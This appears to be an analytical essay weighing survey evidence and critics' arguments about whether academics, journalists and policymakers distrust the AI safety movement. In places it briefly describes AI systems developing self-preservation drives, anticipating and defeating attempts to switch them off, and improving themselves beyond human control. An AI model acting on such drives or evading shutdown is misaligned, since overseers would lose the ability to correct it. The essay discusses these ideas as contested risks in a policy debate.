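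The experts were far more enthusiastic about AI than the public but almost as worried about weak regulation. When asked whether the government would regulate AI too much or too little, 21% of experts and 16% of the public were unsure. Among the rest, about seven in ten in each group feared too little regulation. Since 76% of experts expect to benefit personally from AI and 56% worry about too little regulation, at least 32% must hold both views.

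Experts who want regulation may not be thinking about catastrophe. The question didn't specify what the rules would cover, and the experts' most common worries included people getting inaccurate information from AI (70%) and AI being used to impersonate people (about two-thirds).

The expert figures describe only the people who replied. Pew Research Center emailed 7,933 authors and presenters from 21 conferences, and about 13% completed the survey. Pew did not weight their answers because there are no reliable figures on the make-up of the profession. The conferences included trade shows and AI ethics meetings as well as research conferences, so the sample mixes people who sell AI with some of its academic critics, and a different mix could have produced a different average.

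Experts and the public often differ in other fields too. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites research on health, nuclear waste and nanotechnology in which the two groups judged risks differently. Such a gap can exist without any distrust of campaigners.

### Eighteen risks, from lost privacy to extinction

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller survey that covered catastrophes directly. In October 2023, 118 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and 396 American registered voters assessed 18 scenarios, ranging from weaker privacy and biased hiring to a terrorist attack with an AI-designed biological weapon and human extinction. They estimated how likely each scenario was in the next decade or two and how much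 it would affect society, from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

Voters thought the risks were both more likely and more severe than the experts did. The difference was about twice as large for severity as for likelihood (0.65 against 0.31 on the statistical model's scale). But the two groups ranked the risks similarly. Both considered existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging if they happened. Voters wanted slower development, while more of the experts preferred the current pace or a faster one.

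However, the experts didn't appear friendlier to industry than voters. About 15% of experts said the companies developing AI should manage the risks, compared with about 26% of voters. More than half of each group chose a single option that combined international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations. That option is too broad to show what respondents think of advocacy groups, since someone who wanted a treaty and had no interest in nonprofits could have chosen it.

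This comparison is weak evidence for any effect of expertise. Gruetzemacher's team emailed 8,000 authors, and only about 1.5% took part. The team weighted the voters to match the electorate but had no comparable figures for the experts. The experts came from around the world, 84% were men, and their average age was 32, compared with 44 for the American voters. Any differences in the two groups' answers could therefore reflect nationality, sex or age as well as occupation. The team also included staff of Rethink Priorities and a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so it wasn't wholly independent of the AI safety movement, although the scenarios also covered the concerns of AI ethics.

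### The same forecast and a different rule

People who agree about what AI will become can still disagree about what to do. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about AI that could perceive and feel, for example by experiencing pleasure or pain. Both groups thought such AI was unlikely to exist yet. The researchers' median estimate of the chance that it would exist by 2034 was 25%, and the public's was 30%. For 2100, the medians were 70% and 60%. Across all the forecasts, the difference between the groups' timelines was too small to distinguish from chance.

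Researchers and the public differed much more on rules. Among the public, 66% agreed that governments should regulate this kind of AI immediately, while researchers were split, with 41% in favour and 40% against. The public was also more likely to agree that developers should never choose to build it (41%, compared with 17% of researchers). Each respondent saw only half of the policy and risk statements, so roughly 290 researchers and 410 adults answered each one. Even so, the 25-point gap on immediate regulation is much larger than its margin of error of about 7 points.

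Much of the disagreement seems to be about timing. Majorities of both researchers (78%) and the public (70%) rejected the idea that governments should *never* regulate such systems. Many researchers must therefore accept regulation in principle but not want it yet, which makes sense if they think the technology doesn't exist. Most researchers (68%) and most of the public (85%) also agreed that developers should start putting safeguards in place now.

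The subject is not among the movement's main concerns, and a respondent might have wanted regulation to protect the AI rather than people. Still, it shows that researchers can be less keen than the public on immediate regulation without being more sceptical about where the technology is going. A legislator who saw only the researchers' answer on immediate regulation might wrongly conclude that they dismissed the whole subject.

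### One sentence put to different audiences

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in the AI safety movement, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to give priority to reducing the risk that AI wipes out humanity, as with nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers to whole societies. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

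Several groups have since asked people whether they agree. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 adults from an opt-in panel within days of publication and modelled the results to match the population. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares two other surveys with its own poll of the audience at a Harvard talk.

| Audience | Date | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
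| US adults | June 2023 | 59% |
| US voters, in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute | July 2023 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | about 40% |
| Audience at a Harvard talk on extinction risk, beforehand | March 2026 | 93% |
| The same audience, afterwards | March 2026 | 96% |

The 11-point gap between the two national polls may not reflect any difference in opinion. Rethink Priorities let people give a neutral answer, and 12% did, while 26% disagreed. Among those who either agreed or disagreed, 69% agreed, almost the same share as in the YouGov poll. If YouGov offered no neutral option, that alone could explain the gap. The polls also sampled different populations, all adults for Rethink Priorities and voters for YouGov.

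The Harvard undergraduates' answers may support the claim about elites, since some of the students will end up in Congress or at large newspapers, but undergraduates at one university have no influence over AI policy yet. Age might explain part of the difference between the students and the country, but probably not all of it. In the Rethink Priorities poll, people aged 18 to 24 disagreed with the statement more than any other age group, though a majority of them still agreed. The students also answered a year later.

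The audience at the talk agreed almost unanimously, but they had chosen to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Only about half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys, and only 25 of those 89 were students, faculty or university staff. The 93% is therefore a poor guide to opinion at Harvard or among any elite.

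The date of a survey also matters, because some objections in 2023 depended on what AI could do at the time. One respondent to a follow-up survey by Rethink Priorities thought the danger couldn't be close when Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take down a text message. That objection is weaker now, and people who shared it might answer differently today.

Rethink Priorities' follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, is the best evidence here on whether people who reject the statement distrust those behind it. In a new sample, 31% disagreed with the statement, and the report sorts their explanations into themes. The most common was that other priorities were more important (36%), with climate change a frequent example. Others said that AI wouldn't cause extinction (23%) or wasn't a threat yet (22%), and about 9% thought people would keep AI under control.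 All of these are arguments about the risk. The closest thing to an attack on the campaigners came from the 3% who compared the danger to science fiction, one of whom thought "these people" watched too many films.

Respondents were explaining their view of a statement, though, and had no particular reason to discuss the motives of whoever wrote it, so the absence of complaints about donors or hidden agendas is only mild evidence that distrust wasn't the main reason for disagreeing. One respondent who denied that AI posed an extinction risk still wanted people to use it carefully and monitor it, so disagreeing with the statement doesn't always mean opposing safety measures.

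In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, 1,321 estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Kestin and Soares report that the median answer was 5% and the average 16%. Rethink Priorities asked the public about the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 and found a median of 15% and an average of 26%. The researchers' question covered more outcomes and had no deadline, which should have raised their estimates, so the public probably sees more danger than they do.

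The public's percentages are not very reliable, however. The most common answer was around 1%, and a long tail of high guesses pulled up the average. Only 13% said there was no chance, whereas 66% chose "not at all likely" in an earlier Rethink Priorities survey that April, which offered verbal options. Opinion can hardly have changed that much in two months, so many people who think the danger is negligible must be giving a number above zero when a pollster asks for one.

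### Researchers who don't know the safety literature

*Pulse* found that few Americans know what effective altruism is. Many AI researchers are also unfamiliar with the basic ideas of the AI safety movement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI reliably pursue human values and interests. 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation.

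Respondents' beliefs formed two loose clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could simply turn off any that misbehaved, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation, and wanted more caution. They were also more likely to be safety researchers.

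The clusters aren't two opposing camps. Field drew a link between beliefs wherever the correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in another. According to the abstract, 78% agree that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% in the results table), and 43% agree that these risks are generally overstated. At least 20% must therefore agree with both statements. These views are compatible, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want the people who build the technology to take it seriously.

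The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts. "Scalable oversight" is the study of how to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of the respondents who knew the term, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those who didn't. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

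There is only weak evidence that sceptics doubt the risks because they are unfamiliar with safety concepts. That explanation is comforting for the movement because it implies that better communication would win the sceptics over. But familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, and the causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Safety researchers, about 9% of the sample, know the terms and are worried, so they alone could account for much of the pattern.

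Field also ran a small test of the explanation, asking respondents to read one of four passages chosen at random. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. None had a clear effect on opinions. A few minutes of reading can't undo years of ignorance, but Field's explanation still has to account for this result. The Harvard audience doesn't fit the explanation either. Before the talk, people who knew more about the arguments gave roughly the same risk estimates as people who knew less, although everyone there had chosen to attend.

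The survey has other limits. About 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and researchers interested in safety may have been more willing to reply. The ERA Fellowship, a programme for AI safety research in Cambridge, funded the work and supplied most of the safety researchers. Grace and colleagues' survey was 25 times as large and also found widespread concern. According to Field, roughly 40% of respondents to that larger survey put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

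Field included one statement close to an opinion of the movement's work, that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Only 17% agreed. People in industry rejected it slightly more firmly than safety researchers did, but the difference means little because there were fewer than 20 people in the first group and about 10 in the second. Respondents could also think safety research is worthwhile without trusting the people who lobby for laws based on it. Still, if AI researchers were widely hostile to the movement, we would expect more than one in six to call its main activity a waste of time.

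### How much of the gap is due to who the experts are

Most of the experts in these surveys are men, and men worry less about AI than women do, so part of the gap with the public could come from the experts' gender mix. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer argues that scholars often overlook this kind of explanation. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), he attributes many gaps in political attitudes to "basic compositional differences" and not to what elites know about the subject.

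The first part of Kertzer's evidence is a collection of experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. In such an experiment, researchers might tell half of each group that a hostile country is a democracy and measure how much this changes their support for using force. Kertzer then compared the size of the change in the two groups. Guntermann and Lenz, in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, report that the change differed significantly between the groups in only 19 of 162 comparisons. Samples of elites are usually small, though, so the experiments may have missed some real differences.

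The second part is more relevant to AI because it concerns attitudes. Kertzer found that elites and the public had similar views on foreign policy after controlling for demographics, and Guntermann and Lenz confirmed this using a different method. According to the blog, the lesson is that elites argue more from their class and demographic biases than from their expertise. If the same were true of AI, a gap between officials and the public would reflect who becomes an official more than how holding office changes a person's opinions.

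In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited about AI, which gives 56% for an electorate that is half male. If a group were 80% men, and its men and women held the same views as other people of their sex, its figure would be 0.8 × 47 + 0.2 × 65, or about 51%. The five-point gap would come entirely from the group's smaller share of women, but a reporter could describe the group as less worried than the voters it serves.

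Sex explains very little of the gap between AI experts and the public, however. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025) gives the share who are more concerned than excited separately for men and women:

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 11% | 24% | 15% |
| Public | 46% | 55% | 51% |

These figures imply that roughly 70% of the experts were men. In a sample of the general public with the same proportion of men, about 49% would be concerned. That is only two points below the public's actual figure, which leaves 34 points of the gap between experts and the public. Among both men and women, experts are far less concerned than the public.

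Education probably doesn't explain the rest of the gap. Nearly all AI researchers have degrees, but Quinnipiac University found that people with and without a four-year degree were about equally likely to be very concerned. Kertzer's argument therefore doesn't seem to apply to enthusiasm for AI, where something about being an AI expert does matter. That something need not be knowledge, since people who find a technology exciting are more likely to make a career of it, and may then earn a good living from it.

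Experts' trust in companies depends more on where they work than on their being experts. Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 59% of the public and 39% of experts at private companies. Sex is unlikely to explain the 21-point gap between the two groups of experts. Even if half of the university experts were women and all of the company experts were men, women and men would have to differ by 42 points to produce it.

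The university researchers may distrust AI companies because they have no stake in them, or they may have stayed at universities because they already distrusted the companies. Either way, an average for all AI experts is a poor summary of whom they trust. The same could be true of trust in the AI safety movement. Company researchers might suspect the movement of wanting to stop their work, while university researchers might suspect it of being too close to the companies.

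## What academic and journalistic critics object to

Premise 3 holds that many academics, journalists and policymakers distrust the AI safety movement. Most of the evidence about academics and journalists comes from individual critics' writing. Their main objections are that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that forecasts of superintelligence are too speculative to guide policy, that a rich and closed network has undue influence, and that the movement's warnings advertise AI companies' products. Not all of these objections amount to distrust. Finding a forecast too speculative is only disagreement, but a scholar who calls the warnings a sales pitch doubts the movement's honesty or judgement.

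### Distraction from present harms

In 2023, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), argued that AI companies use talk of extinction to distract regulators with imaginary scenarios. Their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, lists harms AI already causes, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. A *Nature* editorial had a similar message that year. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

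In a 2024 paper, DAIR founder Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with very broad abilities, to the eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. They group several beliefs popular in Silicon Valley, including effective altruism and longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL. They argue that the movement to build AGI uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

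This is clearly distrust, but its target is very broad. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, reasonably asks whether the label is informative. It covers both the head of an AI company and the protesters outside his office, so we can't use it to explain what they disagree about. A safety researcher's intellectual ancestors are also weak evidence of what that researcher believes today.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a more moderate version of the distraction argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, published by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, and explain how the distraction would work. They object to longtermists multiplying the probability of an outcome by the number of people it affects. Suppose a trillion people could live in the future, and a research grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. The grant then saves a million lives on average (10¹² × 10⁻⁶),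 which outweighs almost any measure against biased hiring. Anyone who accepts this arithmetic will nearly always prioritize preventing extinction.

That is a good argument against a kind of reasoning that much of the AI safety movement doesn't need. People who expect a catastrophe within a decade or two worry about those alive now. Among those eight billion people, the same grant would save 8,000 lives on average. Whether it beats a measure against wrongful arrests depends on what each costs and how well it works.

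In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) doubt that talk of existential risk has distracted from current harms. They find little evidence for four effects that critics attribute to such talk: attracting investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, helping companies steer discussion toward the future, and leading politicians to legislate for the future. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risks, but signed several on deepfakes and other current problems. These are selected examples, and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which is part of the AI safety movement. The paper also concedes that there are some real tradeoffs. For instance, cleaning biased training data may do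 little to prevent a catastrophe.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best direct test of whether talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, with hypotheses published before data collection. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about existential risks, all about immediate harms or all about benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

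If the distraction argument were right about individuals, the stories about existential risk would lower people's ratings of immediate harms. The table shows the change relative to the control group.

| Study | Participants | Change in ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability +0.18 (scale of 1 to 5) |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood +0.36, impact −0.42 (scales of 1 to 10) |
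| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability +0.12 (1 to 5), likelihood +0.07, impact +0.11 (1 to 10) |

Testing many hypotheses makes a fluke more likely. After the researchers corrected for this, only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 in the second study, the only result that supports the critics, narrowly missed the usual threshold and didn't recur in the larger third study. The existential stories made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But in the third study, participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever stories they had read.

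Bias toward the AI safety movement is unlikely to explain the result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary from the safety side, points out that Hoes announced the result while calling existential risk "sci-fi doom". The finding also fits *Pulse*, in which people who worried about AI ethics tended to worry about AI's dangers too.

However, the experiments don't settle whether institutions get distracted. People can rate every risk a ten, but a legislature has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also says that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Testing that would require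 tracking grants and hearings over time.

### Too speculative to guide policy

In April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the most influential case against planning for superintelligence, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, normal technologies that still transformed society. They object that both optimists and pessimists treat AI as something like a separate species. If they are right, rules written for superintelligence impose burdens now to prevent something that may never happen.

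*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes six of their claims. These include that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people can keep AI under control without first solving the alignment problem.

AlgorithmWatch adds that a percentage from a survey of AI scientists is a summary of opinions, however precise it looks. We know the probability of heads from tossing coins many times, but nobody has watched many civilisations build superintelligence. *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. For example, a city doesn't need a reliable probability of a dam bursting before it inspects the dam. But an inspection is a much smaller burden than a ban on building dams, so this reply supports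 mandatory testing much better than it supports a long pause.

Other critics grant that superintelligence is possible but argue that people would have many chances to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose answer to an imagined doomsday computer was "don't build one". Campaigners for a pause strongly agree with that advice, so the disagreement is about later chances, such as switching the system off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt these would work, because a system much better than people at planning and persuasion would probably anticipate the attempt.

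AI progress since 2025 has undercut sceptics' predictions about what AI could do. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) recalls a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with good records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. In 2026 AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, and a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

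Williams remains a sceptic, but a more limited one. He accepts that AI is improving quickly and that machines could in principle match any human ability, but he doubts that superintelligence will arrive suddenly and transform the world within a few years. He also admits that none of the arguments for his doubts is decisive, and he thinks governments and others making collective decisions should take that uncertainty seriously.

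Narayanan, a leading critic of the movement's forecasts, has also held to his position. But he makes an important exception for a closed loop in which AI improves itself without people. In September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work AI was doing, he argued that people were treating several separate steps as one. Delegating tasks to AI doesn't automate a whole process, automating a process doesn't guarantee faster progress, and faster progress doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself far more capable. In software, his example, AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release products only moderately faster and still need engineers. Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck in most work, and thinks this helps them stay in control. He considers the closed loop, the process the movement fears most, a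 better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power used.

The computer scientist Cal Newport concedes less. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that self-improving AI is a story futurists have told since the 1960s. But Williams cites an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models have improved at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that most of the current acceleration is probably due to AI itself. Self-improvement is therefore no longer only a story, though Newport can still argue that it will stall.

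This makes "too speculative" a poor reason for ignoring forecasts about capabilities, but it doesn't prove that AI will escape human control, since a system can solve famous mathematical problems and still follow instructions. The "too speculative" objection still has a large audience. In October 2026, The Ezra Klein Show's episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* featured Narayanan and described the essay as extremely influential. *AI is not normal technology*, a rebuttal, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it doesn't show whether the essay is right.

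### Money and access

The charge that a rich network has captured AI policy is directly about trust. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The same year, a Washington Post article described students at elite universities becoming fixated on an AI apocalypse. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the Post article as citing critics who thought the movement's claims "sound closer to a religion than research".

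An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Loi and colleagues regard this as proof of a direct channel of influence. They also note that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the communications researcher who produced the $1 billion estimate of EA spending on AI risk, has tried to map the whole network. Her main complaint is that the network looks like a broad range of independent organisations but depends on a few donors.

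The critics have much of the factual basis right, including that one donor far outspends the rest, but their conclusions are less well supported. Heinrich co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before Katz arrived, which more likely explains his role. Such fellowships are also common in Washington, where the American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices for half a century. The Heinrich case is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show that any vote or bill changed as a result.

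A donor's wealth doesn't make a warning false, but shared funding does affect how much weight to give to agreement. If one donor funds all ten organisations that sign a letter, a senator who treats them as ten independent opinions is overcounting. The same caution applies to the movement's opponents, some of whom also have wealthy backers. Like the safety movement, the AI ethics camp mostly keeps to itself.

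A critical news story also doesn't prove that the reporter is hostile to the movement. Finding out who pays for congressional staff is part of a journalist's job, and a reporter who admired the movement could have written much the same story.

### Warnings as advertising

A company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) examines a popular anecdote about GPT-4 that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has retold. OpenAI published the story in the model's system card, a document describing its training and failures, but left out how much the human testers had prompted and intervened. The magazine calls such stories "the best advertising money can't buy" and suggests this as a motive for making a product sound scarier than it is.

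Other critics describe different rewards for the companies. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* points to an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profits. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, thinks technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable so they can claim to be the only people able to make it safe. The journalist Brian Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, argues that the narrative puts Anthropic and OpenAI in a position to make enormous profits. Newport calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling".

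The critics may mean that companies exaggerate the danger on purpose, or only that the warnings help sales whatever the motive. The claim about motive is hard to reconcile with how companies behave. Swoboda and colleagues observe that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the risks of their products. They also cite a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which a company that profited from alarm would have little reason to do.

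Alarm can also create political trouble for AI companies. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the warning drew 142 million views on X and led many members of Congress to call for new rules, when the companies already feared losing control of the politics. Axios acknowledges that a company warning of catastrophe while spending heavily to speed up AI sounds hypocritical, but adds that the company's staff see models weeks or months before the public does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in remarks quoted by Willison (2026) that the fairest criticism of AI companies is that they haven't delivered the benefits they promised, and that people should make that criticism instead of complaining about marketing.

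The claim about effects could be true even if everyone is sincere. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments support half of it, because stories about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe. Nobody measured whether the stories also made people more eager to buy an AI product or invest in an AI company.

Neither claim has much bearing on campaigners outside the companies. The protesters who want to shut down AI development have no product to sell. They might be helping the companies by accident, but that would be a reason to doubt their tactics rather than their honesty.

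In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, journalists Samrat X and Sharma (2026) acknowledge that technology leaders may have selfish reasons for wanting to slow AI down, but warn that ignoring the danger could be catastrophic.

### Critics who want stricter rules

Politicians sometimes treat criticism of the AI safety movement as support for leaving AI alone. The critics' own recommendations suggest otherwise.

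| Critic | View of the movement | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and Hanna | Hostile | Regulation based on research into present harms |
| Gebru and Torres | Hostile | Building AI for defined tasks that researchers can make safe, not AGI |
| Loi and colleagues | Reject longtermist reasoning but take long-term risks seriously | Assessments of effects on rights, and "robust guardrails" for an uncertain future |
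| Narayanan | Disputes its forecasts | Human oversight, and regulation of AI that improves itself without people |
| Newport | Rejects its forecasts and the companies' warnings | Companies should justify their products' costs, as ordinary businesses do |
| Weiss-Blatt | Hostile | Opposes the movement's proposals |

Of these critics, only Weiss-Blatt clearly opposes both the movement and its main proposals. Bender and Hanna dismiss the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023 as "toothless", meaning too weak. Gebru and Torres urge researchers not to build AGI at all. If that were law, it would be stricter than mandatory testing and close to the ban on superintelligence that some safety campaigners want, although Gebru and Torres have different reasons.

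These critics may still oppose particular bills. Somebody who thinks extinction is a fantasy has little reason to support a law that covers only catastrophic harm from the largest models. But Bender and Hanna, like the union organiser in the earlier example, want regulation even though they distrust the people asking for it.

### How common these views are

The prominent critics show that some academics and journalists are hostile to the AI safety movement, but not that many are. In the closest thing to a count among academics, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh analyzed AI safety and ethics papers and found that only about 1% actively tried to discredit the other side. That figure probably understates hostility, because scholars are more likely to denounce a rival movement in an essay or on social media than in a conference paper. Field asked about the value of safety work, but surveyed only people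 with machine-learning experience, not academics in general.

*Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, includes experts from the arts and humanities. Some felt that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract from pressing problems. One said that books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, two well-known writers on the dangers of superintelligence, contained wonderful stories, but that being easy to talk about didn't make those scenarios the greatest risk. This is a mild form of the distraction argument, made without accusing anyone, and the interviews can't show how many scholars share it.

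The available evidence on journalists is about their coverage. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins to support the view that alarmist reporting on AI often matches existential-risk themes. If so, newspapers have often helped spread the movement's message, though editors may choose frightening headlines to attract readers. Some critics also seem to think they are losing the argument in the press. Merchant says so in his title, and Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complains that safety concerns "completely hijacked" public discussion of AI in September 2026.

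For these two professions, premise 3 rests on prominent examples, which are a poor guide to what most members think. Suppose a university has 1,000 professors, of whom 30 are hostile to the movement. If half of the hostile professors and 1% of the others each write an article about it, there will be 15 hostile articles and about 10 others. About 60% of the articles would then be hostile, although only 3% of the professors are. Editors probably add to the distortion, since an attack makes a livelier article than one by a professor who says she hasn't thought about the subject.

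The best-known critics aren't independent of one another, either. Hanna works at the institute Gebru founded, and Gebru and Bender co-wrote the 2021 paper that compared language models to "stochastic parrots". Counting the three as separate signs of academic opinion is the same mistake as counting ten organisations with one donor as ten opinions.

A better survey would draw random samples of professors and journalists and ask them whether they trust AI safety organisations to be honest about the risks. It would need to include "I haven't heard of them" as an answer, because a historian or a sports reporter may know no more about the movement than anyone else.

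## Policymakers: public hostility, private concern and the shift of 2026

Policymakers and their staff are the remaining group in premise 3. Unlike most professors, they often talk about AI in public, but they choose their words with voters, donors and rivals in mind. A senator might denounce the AI safety movement to please an ally, or praise it to look responsible. Anonymous surveys remove much of the incentive to posture, and the policies that officials adopt provide another check on what they say.

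### Charges from the White House

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that no country would win the future of AI through "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Vance was mostly objecting to regulation rather than criticizing the people who want it, but he also suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their future competitors.

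That October, David Sacks turned the same suspicion into an accusation when he replied to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The essay described AI as grown more than made, and not fully understood by its makers. Sacks said Anthropic was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

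While Sacks targeted a company, Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, attacked the AI safety movement itself. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Krishnan said effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had long been allied with the left and were angry at losing influence. He also accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in" nationwide AI laws through California.

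President Trump went further in six social media posts on one day in September 2026. He called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, compared it to the investigation of his ties to Russia, and alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports. The week before, according to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election and to competition from open-source AI. Premise 3 is therefore true of at least a few policymakers, including the president.

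### The argument behind the charges

The administration also has a serious case against the movement's proposals. Sacks argues that China is the only other country with the talent, resources and expertise to beat the United States in AI. If American companies have to wait for safety reviews and Chinese companies don't, China could take the lead without the world becoming any safer.

The charge of regulatory capture is that a company shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a testing law costs every AI developer $5 million a year. A company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend half. The law would protect the big company from competition even if everyone who wrote it was sincere. A "patchwork" of separate state laws, as Sacks calls it, would make this worse, because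 a start-up would need lawyers for each state's rules.

The argument about costs is sound for rules that apply to everyone, but weaker for rules that apply only to the largest developers. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires more openness from leading AI companies. Nolan reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back it. If the law protected big companies from start-ups, the other big companies should have wanted it too. Anthropic had already spent more on safety, though, so it could still have expected an advantage over its large rivals.

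Trump's version of the argument also conflicts with Sacks's. Trump asked why AI companies would want regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Sacks's argument is that Anthropic wants the same rules because they would make it rich.

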